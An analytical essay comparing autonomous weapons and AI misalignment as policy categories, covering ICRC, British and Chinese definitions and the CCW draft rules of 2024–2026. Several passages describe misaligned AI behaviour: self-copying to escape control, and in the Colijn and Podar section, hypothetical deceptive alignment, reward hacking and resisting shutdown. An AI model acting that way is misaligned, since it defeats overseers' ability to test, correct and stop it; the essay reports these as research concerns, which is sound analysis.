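# Autonomous weapons and AI misalignment: one risk category or two?

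## The two risks and the ways policy combines them

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence often cover both autonomous weapons and AI misalignment. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. UN documents call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. A misaligned AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Governments, funders and campaigners sometimes treat the two as a single problem because both involve machines acting without a person in charge. At other times they give each its own rules, funding and experts. Whether policy does better with one category or two depends a good deal on what the terms cover. Some phrases, especially "loss of control", mean different things in the two fields.

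### Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that waits around a predefined area until a target is located, then attacks. It is remote-controlled if an operator on the ground picks the target, and autonomous if its own sensors do. Such drones first appeared in the 1980s, according to *What are LAWS?*, a guide by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

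*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the fullest account of how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or electromagnetic signals, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. This definition does not require AI. It covers landmines and some of the defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that only helps a human choose targets. UNODA notes that states have not agreed on this or any other definition.

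International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The ICRC argues that applying these rules requires human judgement about the particular situation. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore judge beforehand every strike it could make, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

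States are discussing further rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols. They could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, as the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, points out, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The parties began discussing these weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Since 2024 the group's chair has circulated successive versions of draft rules, known as the "rolling text". In November 2026 the 128 parties gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia contends that existing international humanitarian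 law is enough, but most of the governments taking part replied that it was never designed for automated targeting.

An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its user wants and still be objectionable. Suppose a loitering munition kills only the soldiers its commander meant it to kill. Many critics would still consider this wrong because no person judged each of those deaths individually. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) lists the objections that have dominated the ethical debate: such killing may violate human dignity, leave nobody responsible, or undermine the immunity of non-combatants. Only the last of these depends on the weapon hitting the wrong person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) notes that a government also faces less scrutiny at home when it can attack without risking its own troops,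 a concern that applies to weapons that work well. A weapon can also do harm because it obeys, as when its commander intends a massacre.

The ICRC wants states to adopt two bans on autonomous weapons, which reflect this split. One would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, for example because machine learning changes how the weapon functions after activation. That concern comes close to misalignment. The other would cover any autonomous weapon that targets people directly, even one that is predictable and perfectly aligned.

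### Misalignment and loss of control

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) recounts an often-repeated example of misalignment. OpenAI trained a software agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent raced in a circle instead of heading for the finish line, repeatedly crashing and setting itself on fire, and collected the maximum points. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective but missing its purpose. Misalignment can also arise through goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one throughout training but differs from it after deployment. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming but only sparse and debatable examples of misgeneralization.

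A misaligned system can do harm without a body. Hadshar also describes a health care screening system trained to predict the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients because access to care is unequal, so the software, without anyone asking for this result, rated them as less sick than white patients even when the Black patients had more chronic illness.

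Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to servers outside its developer's reach, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies. Misalignment does not by itself mean loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that an aligned system stays controllable, while a misaligned one may also remain under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. The boat agent was misaligned, but its makers could end the run at any time.

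Definitions of loss of control vary, which complicates any law that relies on the term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Uuk and colleagues use a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades outcomes by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt, as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control.

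The ICRC also warns of a "loss of human control", but it uses the phrase to mean that no human chooses the particular target. Almost all autonomous weapons in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, so nobody has lost control of them under the Singapore definition. A drafter who assumed that the phrase meant the same thing in both cases would be conflating two different problems.

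The evidence for the two risks also differs. Armies already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and mines have left a long record of civilian harm. The first edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists known weaknesses, including hacking, spoofing, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. The evidence on loss of control is mainly experimental. Uuk and colleagues, three of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They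 rated no property above "weakly plausible", a label for the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability.

That review can offer only limited reassurance because it covers systems up to mid-2025, and AI has changed quickly since then. Realistic tests for the most dangerous properties might also be too reckless to run, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. Weapons researchers don't have this problem because they can study cases from actual wars.

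### How far the harm could reach

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The clearest example is an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm that may fall short of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population. Vold and Harris count nuclear war as a clear global catastrophic risk. They add that experts think it is unlikely to end humanity, partly because extinction would have to come from the after-effects rather than the explosions.

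Vold and Harris take a similar view of autonomous weapons. They argue that cheaper wars could lead to extinction only through a long chain of political disruption, failing states and mass murder. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has described a shorter path, in which armed drones somehow learn to function independently of their controllers and go on a rampage. Vold and Harris reply that "somehow" leaves the cause unexplained. Either someone has hacked the drones, which makes a malicious human the cause, or the drones have malfunctioned and acquired goals of their own. In the second case the danger is misalignment, and the system's origin as a weapon explains little.

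The argument that leads from misalignment to extinction has more steps. Vold and Harris set them out as follows:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. They might be unable to control it.
3. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, so the system's goals could conflict with human values.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources, including those that people need to live.

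The conclusion is only that such a system is possible. Vold and Harris thought the risk was very improbable and, like the risk from weapons, indirect. But they wrote in 2021, when they could still describe AI systems as confined to single domains, which is no longer accurate.

| | Autonomous weapons | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention causes the harm | A commander's or a government's | Nobody's; the harm arises despite what developers and users want |
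| How the system fails | It strikes the wrong target because of a crude profile, a fault or enemy interference; it can also work perfectly and be objectionable | It pursues a badly specified or wrongly learned goal, sometimes very competently |
| How far harm can spread | Across the area where the weapon is active, and further if a war starts or escalates | Wherever the system runs; in the extreme case, to all of humanity for good |
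| What evidence exists | Use in armed conflict, including decades of experience with mines | Many cases of specification gaming; for loss of control, a rating of "weakly plausible" from Uuk and colleagues |
| Who can regulate | States, through treaties and command of their own forces | AI developers, national regulators and the European Union |
| By what means | IHL, a possible CCW protocol, legal review of new weapons, limits on targets, area and duration | Testing before release, technical safeguards, monitoring, incident reporting |

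The two risks are regulated in largely different ways. A limit on how long a munition may circle would not have affected the health care software. Rules on misalignment mostly address general-purpose models, which are AI models, such as large language models, that can do many kinds of task. Neither the EU's Code of Practice for these models nor companies' own safety frameworks apply to landmines. The Code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that need assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so.

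### Where published classifications put them

Researchers who sort AI risks agree fairly well that weapons and misalignment belong in different places. They disagree about where the weapons go.

Vold and Harris treat the control problem, the AI arms race and the weaponization of AI as separate arguments. The control problem is an accident risk, because the system behaves in ways nobody intended. An arms race is a structural risk, because the technology changes states' incentives. Weaponization is a misuse risk, and it includes autonomous weapons as well as use by terrorists and hackers. Vold and Harris also separate the arguments by novelty, since the control problem did not exist before people built intelligent machines, while people have always turned technologies into weapons.

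Hendrycks and colleagues list catastrophic AI risks in a single scheme with four headings: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They place autonomous weapons under the AI race because they see military competition as the force behind these weapons. Misalignment falls under rogue AIs, which they call a more technical problem than the others. They describe autonomous weapons as a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophes that include loss of control, but they propose different remedies for the two risks. For the race, they propose regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For rogue AIs, they mainly propose research.

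Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause to find where someone could intervene, and they too file autonomous weapons under misuse. The label is an awkward fit because they define misuse as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which covers firing any autonomous weapon, even to defend a ship against an incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing the risk to the race, but that draws attention away from the commander who decides to launch. Bengio and colleagues' report covers general-purpose AI and has no chapter on autonomous weapons.

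The two risks can therefore appear on the same list and still belong to separate categories. Grey and Segerie also caution that many real cases combine several causes. Even a good classification will have hard cases, such as an armed drone whose general-purpose model misinterprets its orders.

### Three ways of combining the risks

Policymakers combine autonomous weapons and misalignment into a single risk category when they build that category into a definition, a budget or an institution, whereas a taxonomy in a paper doesn't commit anyone to anything.

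What a rule covers depends on how it defines its terms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) automatically counts legal provisions on loss of control as relevant to general-purpose AI, because it holds that narrow systems do not pose this risk. The only other provisions it treats this way are those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a law about munitions that match radar signatures would not automatically count. A weapons treaty could also be too narrow if it defined autonomous weapons by their use of AI, because that would exclude mines and many older systems.

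Ranking the two risks or dividing a budget between them requires a common measure. Uuk and colleagues warn that risks with complicated causes tend to look less well evidenced than simple ones even when the danger is comparable, so a uniform standard of proof would favour the weapons risk. But they also point out that tests of persuasion or self-replication help with both misuse and loss of control, which is a practical reason to fund some work jointly. Budgeting also raises the distraction claim, that attention to one AI risk takes attention or money from another.

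Policy can combine the two risks by making one body, treaty or statute responsible for both. The same members and procedure would then apply to both risks. If the CCW took on misalignment, any single party could block rules on it, and the companies that build the models would not be parties. The most common way to separate the risks by law is a military exemption, a clause that excludes military or defence uses from the scope of an AI law or body. Some advocates prefer to address the risks in sequence rather than together. They argue that agreeing on rules for autonomous weapons sets a precedent that prepares the world to govern more general AI.

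To judge whether any of these choices mattered, one has to establish what somebody joined or separated, and in which of the three ways. A speech that only mentions killer robots and superintelligence together joins very little. One also has to identify the decision that followed, such as a vote, grant, clause or contract, and show that the category caused it. This is usually the hardest part, because other explanations are often sufficient. For example, Jurist attributes the CCW's failure to agree on treaty negotiations in November 2026 to the consensus rule and to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Nothing in that account suggests that a clearer distinction between weapons and misalignment would have changed a vote. Finally, one has to ask who gained or lost, since a category that suits a defence ministry or a research funder may leave civilians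 in a war zone with less protection.

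## British and Chinese definitions of autonomous weapons

Britain and China both defined autonomous weapons by traits of very advanced AI, though neither government was writing about misalignment. Britain reserved the term for machines that understand what their commanders want, and China for machines that nobody can stop and that learn more than people expect. Hardly any weapon in service has these traits, so the definitions greatly narrow what a promise or treaty on autonomous weapons would cover.

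### Britain's distinction between automated and autonomous

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note on drones, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (30 March 2011), distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. It defines an automated system as one that responds to sensor readings by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a person may still supervise it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

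The ministry went further, saying that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a human does. No drone in service or development met this definition. The ministry expected manufacturers to sell drones with very complex control rules as "autonomous", but its staff were to regard these as automated, provided someone could show that the drones followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

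In August 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence replaced the note with a new doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which kept both definitions almost word for word and set out a policy based on them. The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It added that such weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, if at all. It classed Phalanx, a 1980s gun system that can shoot down incoming fire without a human command, as automated.

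The UK Ministry of Defence separated the two words partly because manufacturers and foreign forces often used them interchangeably, so an officer could not tell from a sales brochure what a machine did. The distinction also matters for legal responsibility, which may fall on the last person to order a particular action. The ministry pointed out in 2017 that this assumes the system will keep behaving predictably after the order. That assumption is much less safe for a machine that devises its own plan than for one that follows fixed rules.

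The distinction therefore makes sense for training officers and assigning blame, but it is a poor guide to what states should restrict. A simple rule-following weapon can also strike a target that no person chose, which is what most critics of autonomous weapons object to.

### The Lords' criticism and the government's answer

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries. It told the government to bring the definition into line within eight months, according to *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree on new wording. It was worried about Britain's influence in Geneva, since the definition "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition".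 It also worried that, without clear terms, Britain might come to use more and more autonomous weapons without having decided to.

The American, Norwegian and French governments define these weapons by how much a human is involved, as Army Technology, a defence trade publication, noted in its account of the committee's report. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who gave evidence, told the publication that the ministry had adopted a non-technical sense of "autonomous", related to free will. Roboticists use the word just to describe a robot with sensors that is controlled by a computer program.

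The definition also weakened Britain's promise not to build autonomous weapons. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36 argued that the commitment would be welcome if the definition were not so far-fetched. Under the 2017 doctrine, Britain could keep this promise and still deploy a weapon that selected and attacked people on its own, as long as the weapon followed rules.

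Matt Hancock, then the minister responsible for digital policy, told the committee on the government's behalf that there was no internationally agreed definition and that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate future weapons. On this view, the definition matters little because the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to a weapon whatever a government calls it.

The ministry eventually dropped the definition. It withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power, according to its web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*. A second Lords committee then held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to that inquiry, Tom Watts urged the government to leave "higher level intent" out of any future definition, because the phrase set a standard that might be unattainable and differed from other states'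 usage.

The second committee proposed replacement definitions in its December 2023 report. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement. The government rejected both definitions in February 2024 and declined to adopt any other.

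In the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence argued against an official definition because people tend to treat any such definition as the starting point for a treaty ban. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests", at the worst possible time given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also objected that the Lords' wording is based on what a machine could do, so a ban might cover a system even if its controls prevented any autonomous behaviour in practice.

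The second objection has some merit. The same defensive gun can wait for its crew's approval or fire automatically, and a definition based on capability treats the two modes alike. But the government could have based a definition on the mode in use, and instead it chose to have none. It committed to "meaningful human control" over the whole life of a weapon, with the type and timing of human involvement depending on the context. A high-speed air defence system, for example, might operate more autonomously than a weapon in a crowded city.

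### China's five traits and two classes

China's diplomats supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in December 2016, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). Their next position paper, in April 2018, omitted that support and introduced a definition with five traits. A few days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", and stressed that the ban would cover only use. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

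China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), dated 9 August 2022, sets out the traits as follows:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon has a sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop the weapon after it has started.
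4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

In 2018 China used these five traits to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. By 2022 it was using them to define "unacceptable" systems. It argued that weapons with all five clearly have "anti-human characteristics" and that states could prohibit them by treaty. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous, but they always stay under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable systems.

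A ban on the first class would require militaries to give up very little. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, notes that no military seems interested in a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. A weapon with indiscriminate effects would already violate the rule of distinction. The fifth trait seems to describe machine learning that continues during combat, which an enemy could exploit by giving the weapon misleading experiences to learn from. Kania concludes that the definition excludes the kinds of weapons that most militaries, including China's, are developing.

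China has not formally revised this position. It still required a banned weapon to have all five traits through the GGE's 2025 sessions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In October 2025 China told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on how to characterise the weapons and on the scope of regulation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). About a week later, 156 states backed a resolution calling for the GGE to finish its draft elements, and China abstained.

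China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, endorses the GGE's work and asks for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. It neither repeats the five traits nor withdraws them. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting on 15 June 2026 that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. Taken literally, that would rule out far more weapons than the unacceptable class covers. But China described acceptable weapons in similar terms in 2022 and left them to national regulation, so Shen's demand need not mean that China now wants a wider ban.

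### Three weapons under each definition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon by its function, as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group reached provisional consensus on that wording in December 2025, so neither Britain nor China blocked it.

A radar-seeking loitering munition follows rules, so the British doctrine would class it as automated. The ministry would not have called it an unmanned aircraft, a term it kept for machines that normally come back. The munition may have three of the five traits in China's definition, since it is lethal, may complete its whole task without human control, and cannot be stopped if it has no recall function. It lacks the other two because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Bode and colleagues (2023) note that loitering munitions, which armed forces have reportedly used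 in recent conflicts, could qualify as autonomous weapons.

The second weapon is a drone that a pilot steers towards a target until jamming cuts the link, after which image-recognition software completes the attack. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 note listed both a preset response to a lost link and automated target recognition as examples of automation. The drone falls outside China's definition because a person controlled part of the task, and because it seeks a particular kind of target and does not learn. Under the functional definition, whether the drone is an autonomous weapon depends on when the link fails. If the pilot had already picked out a vehicle and the software only tracks it, a human selected the target. If the software finds a vehicle itself, the drone is an autonomous weapon from that moment.

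A ship's automatic missile defence is the easiest case for both governments. The UK Ministry of Defence named Phalanx, one such system, as an example of automation. In China's scheme, such a system would be acceptable as long as the crew could suspend it. One could also dispute whether it meets the lethality test, since its purpose is to destroy missiles.

| Weapon | British definition (2011 and 2017) | China's unacceptable class (2022) | Functional definition |
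|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | No | No | Yes |
| Drone that completes its attack after losing its link | No | No | Only if the software selects the target |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | No | No | Yes, in automatic mode |

China's scheme also does not clearly classify the loitering munition and the drone, which are weapons that armies want to use. Once nobody can recall them, they do not fit the description of acceptable weapons, which people can suspend at any time. But they are not clearly unacceptable, because they lack some of the five traits. The Lieber Institute essay interprets the scheme as permitting any weapon that lacks at least one of the five, provided there is "appropriate" human involvement. The 2022 paper does not settle whether that is correct.

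The two definitions also describe different hypothetical weapons, each based on a different part of the debate about advanced AI. To count as autonomous under Britain's definition, a weapon must understand its commander's intent, though it may still have a human supervisor. If it also acts on that intent, it is well aligned. China would ban weapons that have escaped human control and developed abilities nobody expected, whether or not they understand anyone's intent. This is much closer to what AI researchers mean by loss of control.

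Britain's condition also works less well now that general-purpose models accept broad instructions in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. A drone directed by such a model might meet at least the first part of the old definition, even if a person approved every shot. The loitering munition, which needs no approval, would still have counted as automated.

### Confusion or interest

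Confusion over terms was real, and the British definition probably did not begin as a negotiating tactic. The ministry published it in 2011, before states began discussing these weapons under the CCW, in a note for people who buy and operate drones. But by 2017 the ministry must have known about the mismatch, because it warned its staff that the meaning of "autonomous" differed considerably between countries and described its usage as tied to British policy and to Britain's interpretation of international law.

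The 2024 reply is stronger evidence. The government dropped the old definition, refused the Lords' replacement and continued to oppose a ban, citing defence interests as a reason. If the definition had been an honest mistake that was holding policy back, the government would probably have corrected it and then reconsidered its policy. The definition began as a tool for training officers and became convenient in Geneva, and the government preferred to have no definition once that convenience ended.

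China's reasons are harder to establish. Its military already had a much plainer concept. According to Kania, the military's official dictionary of 2011 describes an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon could be discriminating, easy to switch off and incapable of learning. Chinese officials therefore had a simpler description available, but it defines a different term, and the diplomats who wrote the five traits may not have worked from it.

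China argues for a narrow class on the grounds that states can agree on it. Much of the technology also has civilian uses, so a broader discussion brings in more disagreements and makes any result less likely. China also argues that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. Its model is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but leaves range-finders and other military lasers lawful.

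The laser protocol is a precedent that supports narrow bans in general, but it fits China's proposal poorly. The protocol defines the weapons it bans by what their designers intended them to do, and armies could already build them. China's ban would cover only weapons that meet all five of its conditions, two of which describe a weapon that its own user would be afraid to launch. A closer equivalent would prohibit any lethal weapon that its operators cannot stop.

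Some Chinese officials may sincerely regard the class as realistic. Chinese delegates to the GGE told researchers, in interviews for the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, that they did not consider the definition narrow. They thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in the United States, according to an extract in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post. Diplomats have a reason to defend their government's text, and a weapon without oversight would still have only some of the five traits. But the interviews are evidence that the definition is not purely cynical, as is the Chinese military's preference for centralised command, which Kania expects to make it wary of machines it cannot control.

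A concession from China would be better evidence of its motives. If China is mainly afraid of uncontrollable machines, it should be willing to ban weapons that have only the third or the fifth trait. If it mainly wants freedom to develop its own weapons, it should insist on all five, as it did through 2025. China's internal rules would also be evidence. The Pentagon has a directive that defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, but Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020. A published rule requiring Chinese commanders to approve each target would suggest that the concern about control is genuine, while rules that left loitering munitions unrestricted would suggest that it is not. On the available record, self-interest explains both countries' definitions better than confusion does, though the evidence for this is mostly inference in China's case and a written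 admission in Britain's.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) attributes the great powers' reluctance to regulate these weapons to geopolitical rivalry and the pursuit of military advantage. The United States has long had a functional definition and still opposed a ban, so clearer wording would probably not have changed Britain's position in Geneva. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the sticking point at the CCW conference of November 2026 was Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate", so the definitions did not decide that outcome either.

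The definitions had more effect on what the two governments could promise. Britain could renounce autonomous weapons in 2017 and still keep Phalanx. Under the Lords' wording, it would have had to give up its automatic defences or change the promise. Its later commitment to human control avoids that choice. China could call for a ban while its air force held contests for autonomous swarms. Under a functional definition, that ban would have covered weapons its own military was trying to build.

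## The draft rules on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

The CCW's expert group, the GGE, avoided the problems of the British and Chinese definitions by describing what an autonomous weapon does, regardless of its intelligence. After states provisionally agreed on that wording, much of the remaining argument was about what the rules should require. Several of the draft rules that would have helped protect against software behaving in unintended ways disappeared from the draft in September 2026, and in November the parties to the CCW declined to begin negotiating a treaty. Military interests and the consensus rule explain most of this outcome, while confusion between weapons and general AI risk explains very little.

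### The December 2025 draft

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE on LAWS, compiled the rolling text in 2024 from states' proposals, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text lists possible "elements" of a future agreement and has no legal force. The group's version of 18 December 2025 includes a functional definition that does not mention AI or learning. The definition covers a weapon even if a person set the parameters of its targets in advance, for example by setting it to attack a certain type of radar. It also covers a weapon that only injures people or damages objects.

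The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. That rule is the most relevant to unpredictable software, because it applies whatever the cause of the unpredictability. States were also not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, although they could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures.

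For all other autonomous weapons, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like Britain's commitment to human control, the phrase does not fix how much control is needed, which depends on the circumstances. To make the phrase more specific, the draft said that states "should" keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

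Two further measures come close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. One said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". If a commander sent a munition to attack artillery inside a ten-kilometre square, its software could adjust the flight path, but it could not use its sensor data to switch to supply trucks or search a larger square. The clause did not forbid all learning, and it did not specify which changes are significant.

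The other measure was that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon should destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a timer but no radio link could comply, even though nobody could recall it in flight. This is weaker than a recall requirement in one respect, but a timer separate from the targeting software would still work if that software did not respond to commands.

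### Colijn and Podar's criticism

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that negotiators were placing too much confidence in testing and human oversight. They were responding to the September 2024 version of the rolling text. Their white paper lists nine risks and pairs each with an assumption that they think fails. Five of the risks come from research on misalignment:

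- Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. In their example, a system has to reduce the enemy's presence, which it measures by the sound of gunfire, so it attacks construction sites and fireworks.
- Specification gaming, as they use the term, is exploiting loopholes in rules or constraints. It overlaps heavily with reward hacking. Their example is a weapon that learns to attack bridges and power plants because this weakens the enemy.
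- Goal misgeneralization, in which a wrongly learned goal shows up only after training, could lead a drone meant to track enemy movements to follow aid convoys.
- Deceptive alignment means behaving as developers want under supervision and differently after deployment. A surveillance system is accurate in tests, then reports false positives in the field so that nobody shuts it down for underperforming.
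- The stop button problem arises when a system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its task. A unit with orders to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall after the fighting has died down.

The other four are opacity, loss of accuracy over time, behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and a poor grasp of human values. Colijn and Podar conclude that states should regulate the classification algorithm rather than the outcomes of using a weapon. They call for adaptive oversight but do not draft a clause that negotiators could adopt. Their examples are hypothetical. They cite general AI research for the mechanisms and report no weapon that has shown deceptive alignment or resisted shutdown.

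### Which failures a simple drone can have

How much of the list applies depends on the weapon. One example is a drone that patrols an area with a camera and an image classifier, which is software trained on labelled pictures to estimate whether a new picture shows an object such as a tank. The drone attacks if the estimate passes a threshold. Its developers froze the classifier before launch, so it does not learn in flight.

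This drone can lose accuracy, which engineers call drift. If the developers trained it on pictures taken in summer, it may do badly in snow. An enemy can also change its vehicles or, as Colijn and Podar mention, its uniforms. The drone is also opaque. Its developers can measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank but may be unable to explain why, which makes its mistakes in new surroundings hard to predict.

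The frozen classifier can also have a milder problem related to goal misgeneralization. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on muddy tracks, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise mud. But it does not try different ways of reaching mud, as a system with a wrongly learned goal might. Reward hacking, as in the gunfire example, requires software that chooses actions to raise a score. The frozen classifier only labels pictures, though developers could build such a drone with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

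Deceptive alignment requires much more. The system has to represent that people are evaluating it, distinguish tests from real use, and have some reason to behave differently in the two. Deliberately resisting shutdown usually requires the system to model its operators and what their order would prevent, though a simpler agent might learn to avoid an off switch it encountered during training. The classifier can neither deceive its evaluators nor deliberately resist shutdown, so if the drone flies on after a recall order, the likely cause is jamming or a broken receiver. A general-purpose model that planned a mission and directed a dozen drones could, in principle, have every failure on the list.

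The December 2025 draft addressed more of these problems than Colijn and Podar's criticism of the earlier version might suggest. States were to test weapons in realistic simulations and review any modification that significantly affected targeting, which would help against drift. The clause on mission parameters would have ruled out a weapon that redefined its own targets during a mission. A separate timer would have limited the damage from a weapon that ignored its operators. The draft offered little protection against deceptive alignment, because it relied heavily on testing and a deceptive system would pass the tests.

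### What the final report left out

In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) called the definition "workable and principled" and asked states to keep the prohibitions and not to narrow the definition. It again proposed that any binding treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge would not qualify, because it becomes a military objective only through its location or how an army uses it. In a statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, also called for a broad definition, arguing that states could reject "the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control only if the rules had a wide scope.

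The chair issued a new rolling text in June 2026, a draft final report in July and a revision on 3 September, the day before the deadline (UNODA document list, 2026). By then the text no longer included the rule against manufacturing unlawful weapons. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted this in that day's debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Norway described the text as a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker.

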